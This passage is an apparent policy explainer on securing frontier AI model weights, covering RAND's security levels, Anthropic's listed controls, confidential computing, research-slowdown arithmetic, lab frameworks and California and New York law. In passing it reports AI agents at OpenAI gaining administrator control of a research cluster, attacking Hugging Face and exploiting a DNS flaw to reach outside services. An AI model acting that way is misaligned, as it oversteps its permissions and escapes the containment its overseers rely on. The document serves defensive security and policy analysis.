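The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they wouldn't stop thieves and would severely harm legitimate use. Both sides could be right, partly because a limit like the capped server's leaves ample room to export a table but severely restricts researchers who need to export activations.

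### Approval from a second person

A permitted interface protects little if one person can change it. An engineer who can edit the reviewed functions could add one that returns the weights, and an administrator could raise the cap. At SL3, at least two people must therefore approve any change to sensitive code. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass this rule, either by forcing a change through or by editing the files directly.

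Labs sometimes have good reasons to copy a whole model, for example when they open a new data centre. RAND requires several people to approve each such request, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The approvers also fix the number of copies in advance, and the lab records what happens.

LiteLLM's October attacker got past a two-person rule by using two stolen accounts. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the interface and accepting it. The delay is meant to guard against an attacker who controls several employees' devices and tries to push a change through overnight. A similar delay on releases at LiteLLM would have given the engineers a day to notice a release that none of them had started.

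Reviewers can also start approving requests out of habit. Anthropic wrote in its February report that employees' review of their coding agents' commands seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because employees almost never see a malicious one. The same could happen with requests for weights if researchers make them every day. Permitted interfaces make such requests rare, so the second person has time to ask what each one is for.

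A lab also has to make sure that an AI agent can't act as the second person or grant itself access. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent but didn't give it permission to manage access controls.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls that protect its weights. The company may have others, since it said in May 2025 that its new ASL-3 protections included more than 100 controls. The table compares the ten listed controls with the closest measures in RAND's levels.

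| Anthropic's control | Closest RAND measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments | SL3 caps output where researchers run their own code; SL4 caps all connections in hardware | Anthropic enforces its limits in the network and doesn't publish the rate |
| A second employee approves access to weights | SL3 requires two people for changes to sensitive code and several for full copies | Anthropic doesn't say what people can do once they have access |
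| Only approved programs run on employees' devices | SL4 | RAND's rule covers every device with access |
| Hardware security keys for logging in | SL2 | None apparent |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights | SL3 has a similar rule for the company network | RAND also checks each device's software and settings |
| Blocks on saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's control | SL3 allows only a few central storage locations | Anthropic doesn't say how many copies may exist inside |
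| Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | SL2 requires a new login for each sensitive action, or after a short time such as 60 seconds | Anthropic's interval is much longer |
| Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity | SL3 uses dedicated machines; SL4 separates them physically | Anthropic doesn't claim physical separation |
| Central logs with automatic anomaly detection | SL3; SL4 adds logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing | Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone can edit its logs |
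| Sensitive operations only from approved network locations | SL2 allows them only from the internal network or through a secure connection to it | None apparent |

These controls would make it hard for an outside criminal to get in. A stolen password isn't enough without the employee's hardware key and an approved device, and a stolen login token shouldn't work from the attacker's own network.

The ten notable controls Anthropic lists do less to stop an employee who already has access. None of them is a permitted interface in RAND's sense. If a second employee approves a researcher's request and the researcher can then read the weight files, the remaining obstacles to copying them are the limits on storage and outbound data. Anthropic may have restricted interfaces among its other controls, but their absence from the list is a reason to doubt it.

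The difference between software and hardware limits on bandwidth matters most when an intruder gains administrator control, as OpenAI's agents did on one of the company's research clusters. An intruder who controls the network equipment may be able to raise a software limit. RAND's SL4 uses physical limits, such as low-bandwidth cables, which can only be replaced by someone at the data centre. Anthropic called its bandwidth controls "preliminary" in 2025 and now says they make a large theft slower and easier to detect, a more modest aim than preventing it.

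Under ASL-3, Anthropic does not aim to defend against states, sophisticated insiders, or roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new kinds of attack.

ai.rud.is reports that the August 2026 risk report lists the same ten controls, although Anthropic had by then trained Mythos 5 and Model 2. States with new methods of attack and sophisticated insiders were still out of scope. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could currently stop them. It also expected the problem to get worse because AI is making attackers more capable faster than labs are improving their defences.

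Mowshowitz considers ASL-3 inadequate for Model 2, whose theft he thinks would be extremely bad. Anthropic also advises the industry to adopt stronger protections than Anthropic currently has. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company recommends that labs protect their models against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4 as the standard.

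### Confidential computing

Permitted interfaces control what researchers can do, but whoever runs the machine may still be able to read the decrypted weights from its memory. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while a program is using it. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read.

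The lab first has to verify that the right software is running inside the TEE, through a process called attestation. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The lab checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the version it has approved. If both checks pass, the lab can release the key that decrypts the weights. The hardware also encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

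RAND's SL3 bars third-party services from accessing weights. Confidential computing may let a lab rent machines without giving their owner that access, which could help with the worry that employees of Amazon, Google or Microsoft might take Claude's weights from machines their companies host.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't by itself stop a researcher from copying the weights, because it protects a program from the machine around it but doesn't restrict the program inside. If researchers can run their own code in the TEE, that code can read the weights and send them out. RAND therefore sets strict conditions at SL4. The TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. It may run only signed code that the lab has audited in advance, and that code may output only the model's answers. The TEE must also withstand physical attacks, which TEEs on GPUs didn't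 do in 2024. These conditions suit inference but exclude most interpretability work, which would need another interface.

In mid-2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, but RAND didn't consider it ready for production on GPUs. Confidential computing has since become much easier to get. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes support on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. Google Cloud offers it on machines with Hopper chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Nvidia also has a version for AI labs that rent dedicated machines and want to keep the machines' owner from reading their models. Nvidia says SpaceXAI and Dell use confidential computing to protect model weights on customers' premises.

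The newest systems protect larger groups of chips. This matters for the largest models, since a two-terabyte model doesn't fit on eight Blackwell GPUs. VentureBeat describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. By August, Nvidia was increasing production and its partners were shipping systems.

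The slowdown is small if engineers set the system up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its speed, while standard software with poor settings lost 30 to 40%. Most of the avoidable loss came from the extra time it took to send each instruction to a GPU over an encrypted channel. Engineers can reduce this delay by sending instructions in batches.

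Training slowed by 10 to 13%, entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt what they sent each other. Asad and Grunseid used only one machine, so their results don't show how much a training run that spans thousands of GPUs would slow down. They expect communication between machines to be harder to protect efficiently.

Confidential mode also disables the profiling tools that show engineers what a GPU is doing, because those tools could leak protected data. It restricts the GPU's precise timers for a similar reason. An engineer investigating why a new model runs slowly may therefore have to reproduce the problem on an unprotected machine with a less sensitive model.

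Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection works, so their measurements are not evidence of how well it does. Nvidia's product page doesn't say whether the newest chips can resist someone who opens the machine and attacks the hardware directly. Until a lab knows that the chips can resist such an attack, it needs to trust the guards at the data centre.

### Storage at SL4 and SL5

At SL4, weights may exist only in what RAND calls a protected setup, which can be a single server or a whole data centre with a few tightly managed connections to the outside. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near it, and even two people together need further approval to enter. Requests pass through simple hardware that can get an answer from the model, or trigger a training step if necessary, but can't run other programs. RAND suspects that ordinary cloud services can't meet these requirements, though a specialised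 one might.

The hardware limit on output covers every network connection, including the one that carries the model's answers. RAND's example is 5% of the weights' size a year, though it says that setting the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, this is 137 megabytes a day, or about 34,000 answers of a thousand tokens each.

AI agents could use up this allowance quickly. A researcher whose five agents issue 14,400 commands a day, at 400 bytes each, would use almost six megabytes of it, so the limit would cover only about 24 such researchers. A lab could keep the agents' sandboxes inside the protected data centre and let only finished work leave. But the agents would then work close to the weights, and the lab would depend more on the sandboxes and the physical limit on output.

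RAND also wants labs to test the setup from the inside. A program in the protected environment would repeatedly try to copy itself and contact an outside address, and a team would start from the server that holds the weights and look for ways out.

RAND gives labs two ways to store weights at SL5. The first is a network with no outside connections, which RAND expects to contain the training environment and at least the parts of the research environment that need direct access to weights. Staff work there in person and never alone. After several people have checked the data, staff may occasionally take it out on small storage devices, up to a total of 50 gigabytes a month. Over a year, that could reach 60% of a one-terabyte model, so the protection depends mainly on the people who check the data.

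The other option is a new kind of hardware security module (HSM). Existing HSMs are sealed devices that use a secret key without revealing it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites use them to protect their most important keys. RAND's version would hold a model's weights, and its hardware would block any use except inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND expects labs to need these devices for internal deployment as well as for public services.

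When RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, it knew of no such device. Nobody had worked out how the devices would share weights during training, or how a lab could quickly add more copies to meet demand. Since then, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has appeared and confidential computing has spread to whole racks. But these racks still run any software their owner approves, so the people who can approve software could approve a program that copies the weights. RAND's proposed device would not release the weights even if they did.

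## How much does hardening slow research, and when is it worth it?

Restrictions that make weights harder to steal also make them harder to study and improve. There is no known published measurement of how much time researchers lose as a result. The evidence consists of RAND's interviews with experts, a few staff accounts, and statements from labs. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

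A lab that considers only its own interests may find even a modest slowdown hard to justify. If hardening slows research by 10% and a theft would erase a six-month lead, hardening has to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points to save the lab more time on average than it takes up. The case for hardening is much stronger if the lab also counts the harm a thief could do to everyone else.

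### Where the time goes

Short delays can slow research more than long ones if they come in the middle of a task. Suppose a researcher looking for a bug tests a change every 15 minutes, or 20 times in a five-hour day. If working through a protected server adds five minutes to each test, perhaps because the error messages are shorter and harder to interpret, the researcher can run only 15 tests a day. A bug that takes 60 tests to find then takes four days instead of three.

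Approvals are slower, but the researcher can do other work while waiting. The delays add up when each step depends on the one before. RAND's SL4 includes a 24-hour wait for interface changes, so a project that needs five changes in a row loses at least five days, plus the time the security reviews take.

Engineers also have to rebuild research tools that load the weights directly, then update them for each new model. The people who can do this are often the ones who would otherwise be making training faster.

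An isolated room slows nearly everything. Staff have to go there, leave their phones outside and work without the internet. They also lose their usual AI coding agents unless the lab installs a model in the room, and that model's weights then need protection too. Remote staff can't take part. RAND recommends strict rules on remote work from SL2 upwards, so a lab may lose some good candidates who don't want to move.

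Limiting each project to a few people slows research in less visible ways. A colleague who would have recognised a problem immediately may not know the project exists, and two teams may separately run the same failed experiment.

### Safety research may suffer more than product work

Most people who use a model only need its answers, so protecting the weights barely affects them. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Nevo says that model developers, the people who build the infrastructure, and interpretability researchers do need deeper access. He calls limiting their access a "very painful tradeoff".

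Interpretability is probably the hardest case, because a researcher exploring a model often doesn't know what to measure until they have looked at many of its internal values. Nevo says it is contested whether some of this research requires unrestricted read access to large parts of the weights.

Other safety work has similar problems. Researchers have to fine-tune a model to learn how dangerous it could become in the wrong hands, and auditors looking for hidden goals may use interpretability tools. Outside evaluators may lose all access if a lab allows only employees into the protected environment.

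An average can hide how unevenly restrictions slow different groups. Suppose a lab has 1,000 research staff, of whom 900 lose 2% of their working time to new restrictions and 100 lose 40%. The average loss is only 5.8%, but if most of those 100 people work on safety, the lab has slowed its work on understanding its models far more than its work on building stronger ones.

A lab can partly correct for this by choosing whose tools to rebuild first. When OpenAI moved research into more secure environments in August 2026, it prioritized safety and alignment work.

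### Hundreds of people, or a few dozen?

In 2024, Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs he thought took security most seriously. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab drastically cuts that number, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND's SL3 benchmark sets separate limits by type of access: up to 100 people can work through an interface with capped output, 50 can work on an isolated network, and 20 can copy the weights. These limits are less strict than the demand to keep access to the low tens may suggest, because the 100 people can run experiments without being able to copy the weights.

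Part of the disagreement may come from different guesses about how likely any one person is to leak the weights. The table compares giving full read access to 300 people with giving it to 30, assuming that each person is equally likely to leak the weights, independently of the others.

| Yearly chance that a given person leaks the weights | Chance of a leak with 300 people | With 30 people | Reduction |
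|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 26% | 69 points |
| 0.1% | 26% | 3% | 23 points |
| 0.01% | 3% | 0.3% | 2.7 points |

People who believe the top row will think it reckless to give 300 people access, while those who believe the bottom row will see a painful reorganisation that prevents very little. Nobody has good data on which row is right, and the figure must depend on whether a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit the lab's staff.

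RAND thinks better interfaces can ease the conflict significantly, because they let a lab allow fewer people to copy the weights without taking everyone else off their projects. In the example, 270 of the 300 people might keep working through an interface. That is a good argument for cutting read access sharply, but it assumes the interface can do what those 270 people need. Nevo says many employees would complain if they could use only code the security team had approved in advance, and some complained about this to RAND in interviews.

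Better tools might also settle some of the experts' dispute over output limits. In an example from Nevo, a researcher wants to see a chart of some statistic about the weights over a connection limited to 100 bits per second, which Nevo considers about as much as a person can take in. Sending the chart as a 200-kilobyte picture takes nearly four and a half hours. Sending the thousand numbers behind it, and having the researcher's own computer draw the chart, takes a little over five minutes. The same limit can therefore be a minor nuisance or make the work almost impossible, depending on whether the lab has adapted its tools.

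The experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of the drawbacks and benefits varied widely. RAND says that SL4 requires far greater compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

### What staff noticed at OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek's model had been trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

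SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises what several people close to the company told the Financial Times. OpenAI used a system called "tenting" for projects such as o1, a model it developed in 2024. Only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. The company also took parts of its infrastructure offline and required fingerprints to enter sensitive areas. Its systems could no longer connect to the internet without specific approval, which Design & Reuse describes as a way to stop model weights from leaking.

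These changes reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that OpenAI later began giving people access to only what they needed.

This is evidence that a lab can start out too strict and then adjust. It doesn't show how much time anyone lost, since the sources were anonymous and gave no figures. The complaint was also about tenting, which restricts who can know what and mainly protects know-how. A lab could protect its weights quite well without forbidding colleagues to discuss their work.

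### The cost of OpenAI's emergency in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. By 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving the unreleased Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure environments.

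OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued, so the company as a whole lost much less than two weeks.

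A second pause began in September and lasted 11 days, ending on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that experimental models had exploited a flaw involving DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models after tightening controls and barring internet access during frontier training. Together, the two pauses stopped the affected training for 25 days, or about 7% of a year.

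Hardening also adds continuing overhead. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between jobs. If that work used 30% of a lab's research computing, monitoring would add about 6% to the total. False alarms can also interrupt research. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the report is a false positive.

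OpenAI made most of these changes to contain its models, so we can't cleanly infer from them how much protecting weights from thieves slows research. But the two aims overlap. Cutting permanent access rights and separating networks hinders human intruders as well as AI agents, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists encryption and weight protection among the extra controls for Astra.

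The firmest numbers are for how much hardening slows machines, not researchers. In Asad and Grunseid's test, for example, confidential computing slowed training by 10 to 13%. Research would slow by the same amount only if researchers spent all their time waiting for training to finish.

### When does a slowdown pay for itself?

Even without good data, a lab can calculate how effective hardening has to be to make up for the slowdown. If hardening slows research by 10%, the lab loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, each percentage point that hardening takes off the yearly chance of theft saves an average of 0.06 months, so hardening has to take off 20 points to break even.

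In general, the required reduction is the months lost per year divided by the months of lead at stake. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

| Slowdown | Months lost per year | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | 8 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 5% | 0.6 | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 1.2 | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |
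| 20% | 2.4 | 80 points | 40 points | 20 points |

The benefit of hardening is limited by the existing risk. If a lab with a six-month lead has a 15% chance of theft each year, preventing theft wouldn't by itself justify a 10% slowdown, even if security were perfect. Cutting full read access from 300 people to 30 would narrowly justify that slowdown if each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. If each person's chance were 0.01%, the benefit would be far too small.

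The result also depends on who steals the model. A direct competitor might be six months behind, but a country without a leading lab might be three years behind, and then a 10% slowdown would need to cut the risk of theft by only 3.3 percentage points to break even. Nevo says that stolen models could put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But a lab may not care equally about its lead over a competitor and its lead over a country, since a country that steals a model for its weapons programmes won't necessarily take the lab's customers.

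A theft may not erase the whole lead either, since the thief gets only one model and the lab keeps improving its own. If a theft erased only half of a six-month lead, the required reduction would double to 40 points. But a model that can do AI research might help the thief keep up.

The least disruptive measures easily pass this test. Deleting forgotten copies of the weights and replacing permanent passwords with temporary ones might slow research by well under 1%. If the slowdown were 0.5%, a lab with a six-month lead would need to reduce the risk by only one percentage point to justify it. The calculation is more useful for deciding about isolated rooms, strict output limits and drastic cuts in access, which could plausibly slow research by 10% or more.

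### Harm to outsiders

Losing its lead is only part of the harm when a lab's model is stolen. Nevo worries most that someone will use a stolen model to do something terrible, and he points out that it wouldn't matter much in that case if the lab had a better model a few months later.

Suppose the public would accept another 18 months of delay at this lab to prevent one theft. Together with the six-month lead, that makes the theft as bad as losing 24 months, so a 10% slowdown is worth it if it cuts the chance of theft by at least 5 percentage points, rather than 20. If the public would accept 114 months because the model could help someone start a pandemic, the required cut falls to one point.

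The lab bears the full slowdown in its own research but only some of the harm from a security failure, so it has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. The slowdown could also hurt outsiders, such as people waiting for a new medicine, though those who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome it.

### A rival that doesn't harden

Competitors make the calculation harder for the lab. Suppose it has a six-month lead over a rival that advances at the same speed. If only the leader accepts a 10% slowdown, its lead disappears in five years, even without any theft. If both accept it, the leader stays ahead, but both reach each new model later.

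A less secure rival can also make one lab's hardening less useful. Suppose a thief who fails at the leading lab steals the model of a rival that is two months behind. The leader is then two months ahead of the thief, so its security has preserved two months of lead instead of six. Hardening that slows research by 10% would have to reduce the chance of theft from the leader by 60 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the thief had only an even chance of succeeding at the rival, hardening would preserve an expected four months of lead, and the required reduction would be 30 points.

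The same is true of harm to outsiders, because a slightly older stolen model may be nearly as dangerous as the latest one. This is a strong reason for labs to harden together. Bearman wants them to make a joint commitment, with technical and financial support from the US government, and warns against a race to the bottom on security. Bearman sees powerful incentives for labs to do little or nothing without outside pressure.

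Labs sometimes slow down despite those incentives. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that a possible stock market listing and growing competition would normally have pushed OpenAI to speed up. OpenAI slowed down anyway, and it also delayed Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its training and evaluations that summer too. But both companies acted after embarrassing incidents, so their responses are weak evidence of whether a lab would accept the same delay to prevent a theft that may never happen.

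### Starting early or waiting

Some security measures can't be put in place quickly, however much a lab spends. RAND says that parts of SL5 may take years because they involve redesigning data centres and developing new equipment. RAND generally advises labs to get one security level working well before paying for the next, but a lab that must move up several levels within a few years may have to start on the slowest measures early.

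In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that anyone who expects to build human-level AI by 2027 has to start improving security now, even if models won't be worth serious protection for a few years. He adds that labs are already developing the techniques behind human-level AI. He complains that they compare their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than with that of important defence projects.

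Early hardening is also easier to fit around research. A lab can build a new tool to work through a protected interface from the start, or move existing tools one at a time while the old ones keep running. OpenAI had to stop jobs before making them safe. If earlier hardening had prevented both of its pauses, it could have slowed the affected training by almost 7% for a year without losing more time than the pauses did. It might not have prevented both, since the September pause came after weeks of hardening.

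Waiting has advantages too. Confidential computing for GPUs wasn't ready for production in 2024, and a lab that built its own substitute then might now be replacing it with a commercial product. Research methods change quickly, so an interface designed for today's experiments may not suit next year's. These are better reasons to delay expensive custom equipment than to delay simple measures such as removing unnecessary access, which will be useful whatever happens.

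Bearman suggests that labs harden their riskier internal models first, as a pilot for the rest of the company. Bearman also wants labs to survey staff about how stricter security would affect their work, because proposals that ignore these effects will lead to more inertia. A pilot could provide some of the missing measurements if the lab recorded how long similar experiments took before and after the change. The results might overstate the slowdown for the whole company, because the teams that study the riskiest models are likely to need the most access to model weights.

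## What have labs promised, and what does the law require for internal use?

The largest AI companies promise some protection for models they use only internally. They rarely promise protection against states or well-placed insiders, and they can change their promises at any time. California and New York require a lab to publish a security plan and follow it, but don't set a minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's Code of Practice requires protection against insiders, but leaves much of the detail to the company.

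### What five companies promise

Most leading labs publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. How well a framework covers internal models depends heavily on what triggers the lab's duties. If a duty begins only at release, the lab can use a model internally for months without having to protect it in any particular way. A duty triggered by a dangerous ability begins when the lab finds that ability, even if the lab never releases the model.

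The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both triggers. A model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability, such as one that could break into many well-defended systems without human help, also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never deploys it. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough. The rule became relevant in summer 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra and moved research into more secure environments.

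Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its ASL-3 protections on what a model can do, so they should also apply to an unreleased model with the same abilities. The table compares the two companies with three others.

| Company and version | Are internal-only models covered? | From what point? | Against whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | When a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Most criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders |
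| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes at Critical, less clearly at High | Before deployment at High; during development at Critical | Malicious insiders and outsiders, and misaligned models, with no class of attacker named |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, including a review of large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research | When a model reaches a listed capability level | The attackers that RAND's SL2 to SL4 are meant to stop, depending on the capability |
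| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, by limiting access to a small team | When Meta judges a model's risk high or critical | Hacking and exfiltration in general |
| xAI, August 2025 | It makes no distinction | At once | Motivated attackers who don't work for a state |

Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations and says adopting them may depend on whether other developers do the same. Meta promises protection at the critical level only as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. The four older versions of the companies' policies predate California's law on internal use, which took effect in January 2026, so the current wording may go further.

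Even a promise that covers internal models can be too vague to enforce. Most of the twelve company frameworks reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and nobody can show that a company broke such a promise. The paper scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do.

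### Whom Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first put the standard into effect, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic describes this there as a minor revision, but it meant the standard no longer covered many of the people best placed to steal the weights.

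In February 2026 the standard also excluded state programmes that target Anthropic. The company defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, not by their skill, so a junior researcher with that access counts as one.

These exclusions were still in place in early December. The August risk report repeated them, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July, as current. In that version, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but does not extend them to new kinds of attacker.

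Version 3 also separated what Anthropic promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists in biological weapons, or dramatically speed up AI research. For the biological weapons models, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to add defences while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. That is a fair argument against pausing alone, but a weaker reason not to promise stronger security, since a lab can improve much of its security without stopping work.

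Anthropic has separately committed to delay development if it has a clear lead. The commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. With several rivals close behind, Anthropic could seldom be sure that the commitment applied.

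### The threshold Anthropic met in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

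The distinction affects whether outsiders get to see how Anthropic protects its weights. Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer examine a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. The November announcement, read literally, may not trigger a review, because it concerns the company's progress rather than a particular model. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, and Anthropic could have it reviewed anyway. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors, can also demand a review.

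A review would be useful because the reviewer would see the caveats on six of Anthropic's ten security controls, which the public can't read, and everything else except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but not confidential details, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. However, the policy's criteria for reviewers include experience in testing models for dangerous abilities but not experience in computer security. Anthropic can divide a report among several specialists, so it would make sense to include one who knows how thieves get into data centres.

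Twenty days after the announcement, Anthropic delayed the release of a model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might delay it further if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. The delay gives the public more protection against misuse but, like OpenAI's delay of Astra, may keep a powerful model in internal use only for longer.

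### Progress on Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic publishes its security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. The main goal is to complete, by 1 July 2027, a strong majority of a list of improvements meant to harden its internal systems against theft of weights and tampering with training. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to this goal because it was building more of its own data centres.

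Anthropic thought in October that AI might fully automate or dramatically speed up research as soon as early 2027, and said a few weeks later that it had met the threshold. Its main security goal is therefore due almost eight months after the threshold at which its own recommendations to the industry call for SL4. Even if the company meets the goal on time, the roadmap doesn't say that the result will be SL4.

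Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists several more experimental projects that the company considered in February. One was a trial in which everyone at the company, including researchers and the people who train models, would use models only through programmed interfaces, without access to the raw weights. Another was continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, which is directly relevant to the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic chose neither as one of its two projects in April, although it may be working on them elsewhere.

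One of Anthropic's two chosen projects was a small imitation of its research environment under extreme security. In May, Anthropic moved the first deadline from 15 May to 30 September to free people for the main security goal, and wrote that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it was running real workloads in prototype environments to see how much productivity it would lose. The prototypes left out most of the accompanying physical security. Anthropic also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", which is more optimistic than its view in May. The roadmap gives no figures for the lost productivity.

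The second project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic now signs all text that passes between its models and users inside the company, and this has already caught one harmless fault. The method would help detect whether an intruder had replaced or altered a model, but not whether someone had copied one.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the American laws to take effect. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. According to Delaney and colleagues, the framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any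 of this.

Under SB 53, the company must send the state a summary of its internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It must also review whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the law doesn't define "extensively". Two hundred engineers using a model every day would surely qualify, but it's unclear whether ten researchers running thousands of agents would.

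A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4. Because the fine is for breaking a commitment, it also gives cautious developers a reason to commit to less.

SB 53 has weak reporting rules for the theft of model weights. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab that found a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model might have no duty under SB 53 to report it unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

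The law's whistleblower protections may do more for internal security. The law forbids companies from punishing employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The protection covers staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A storage engineer who finds an unsecured copy of a model may not be covered, and would then have to rely on general employment law or company policy. Anthropic's policy lets any employee report a suspected breach of its safety rules, anonymously if they wish.

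New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text on internal use as substantially identical to California's. The New York act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to register with the state, so regulators know which companies to watch. Kwon and Casper find no protection for whistleblowers in the act, and add that registration identifies the developers but not the models they run internally.

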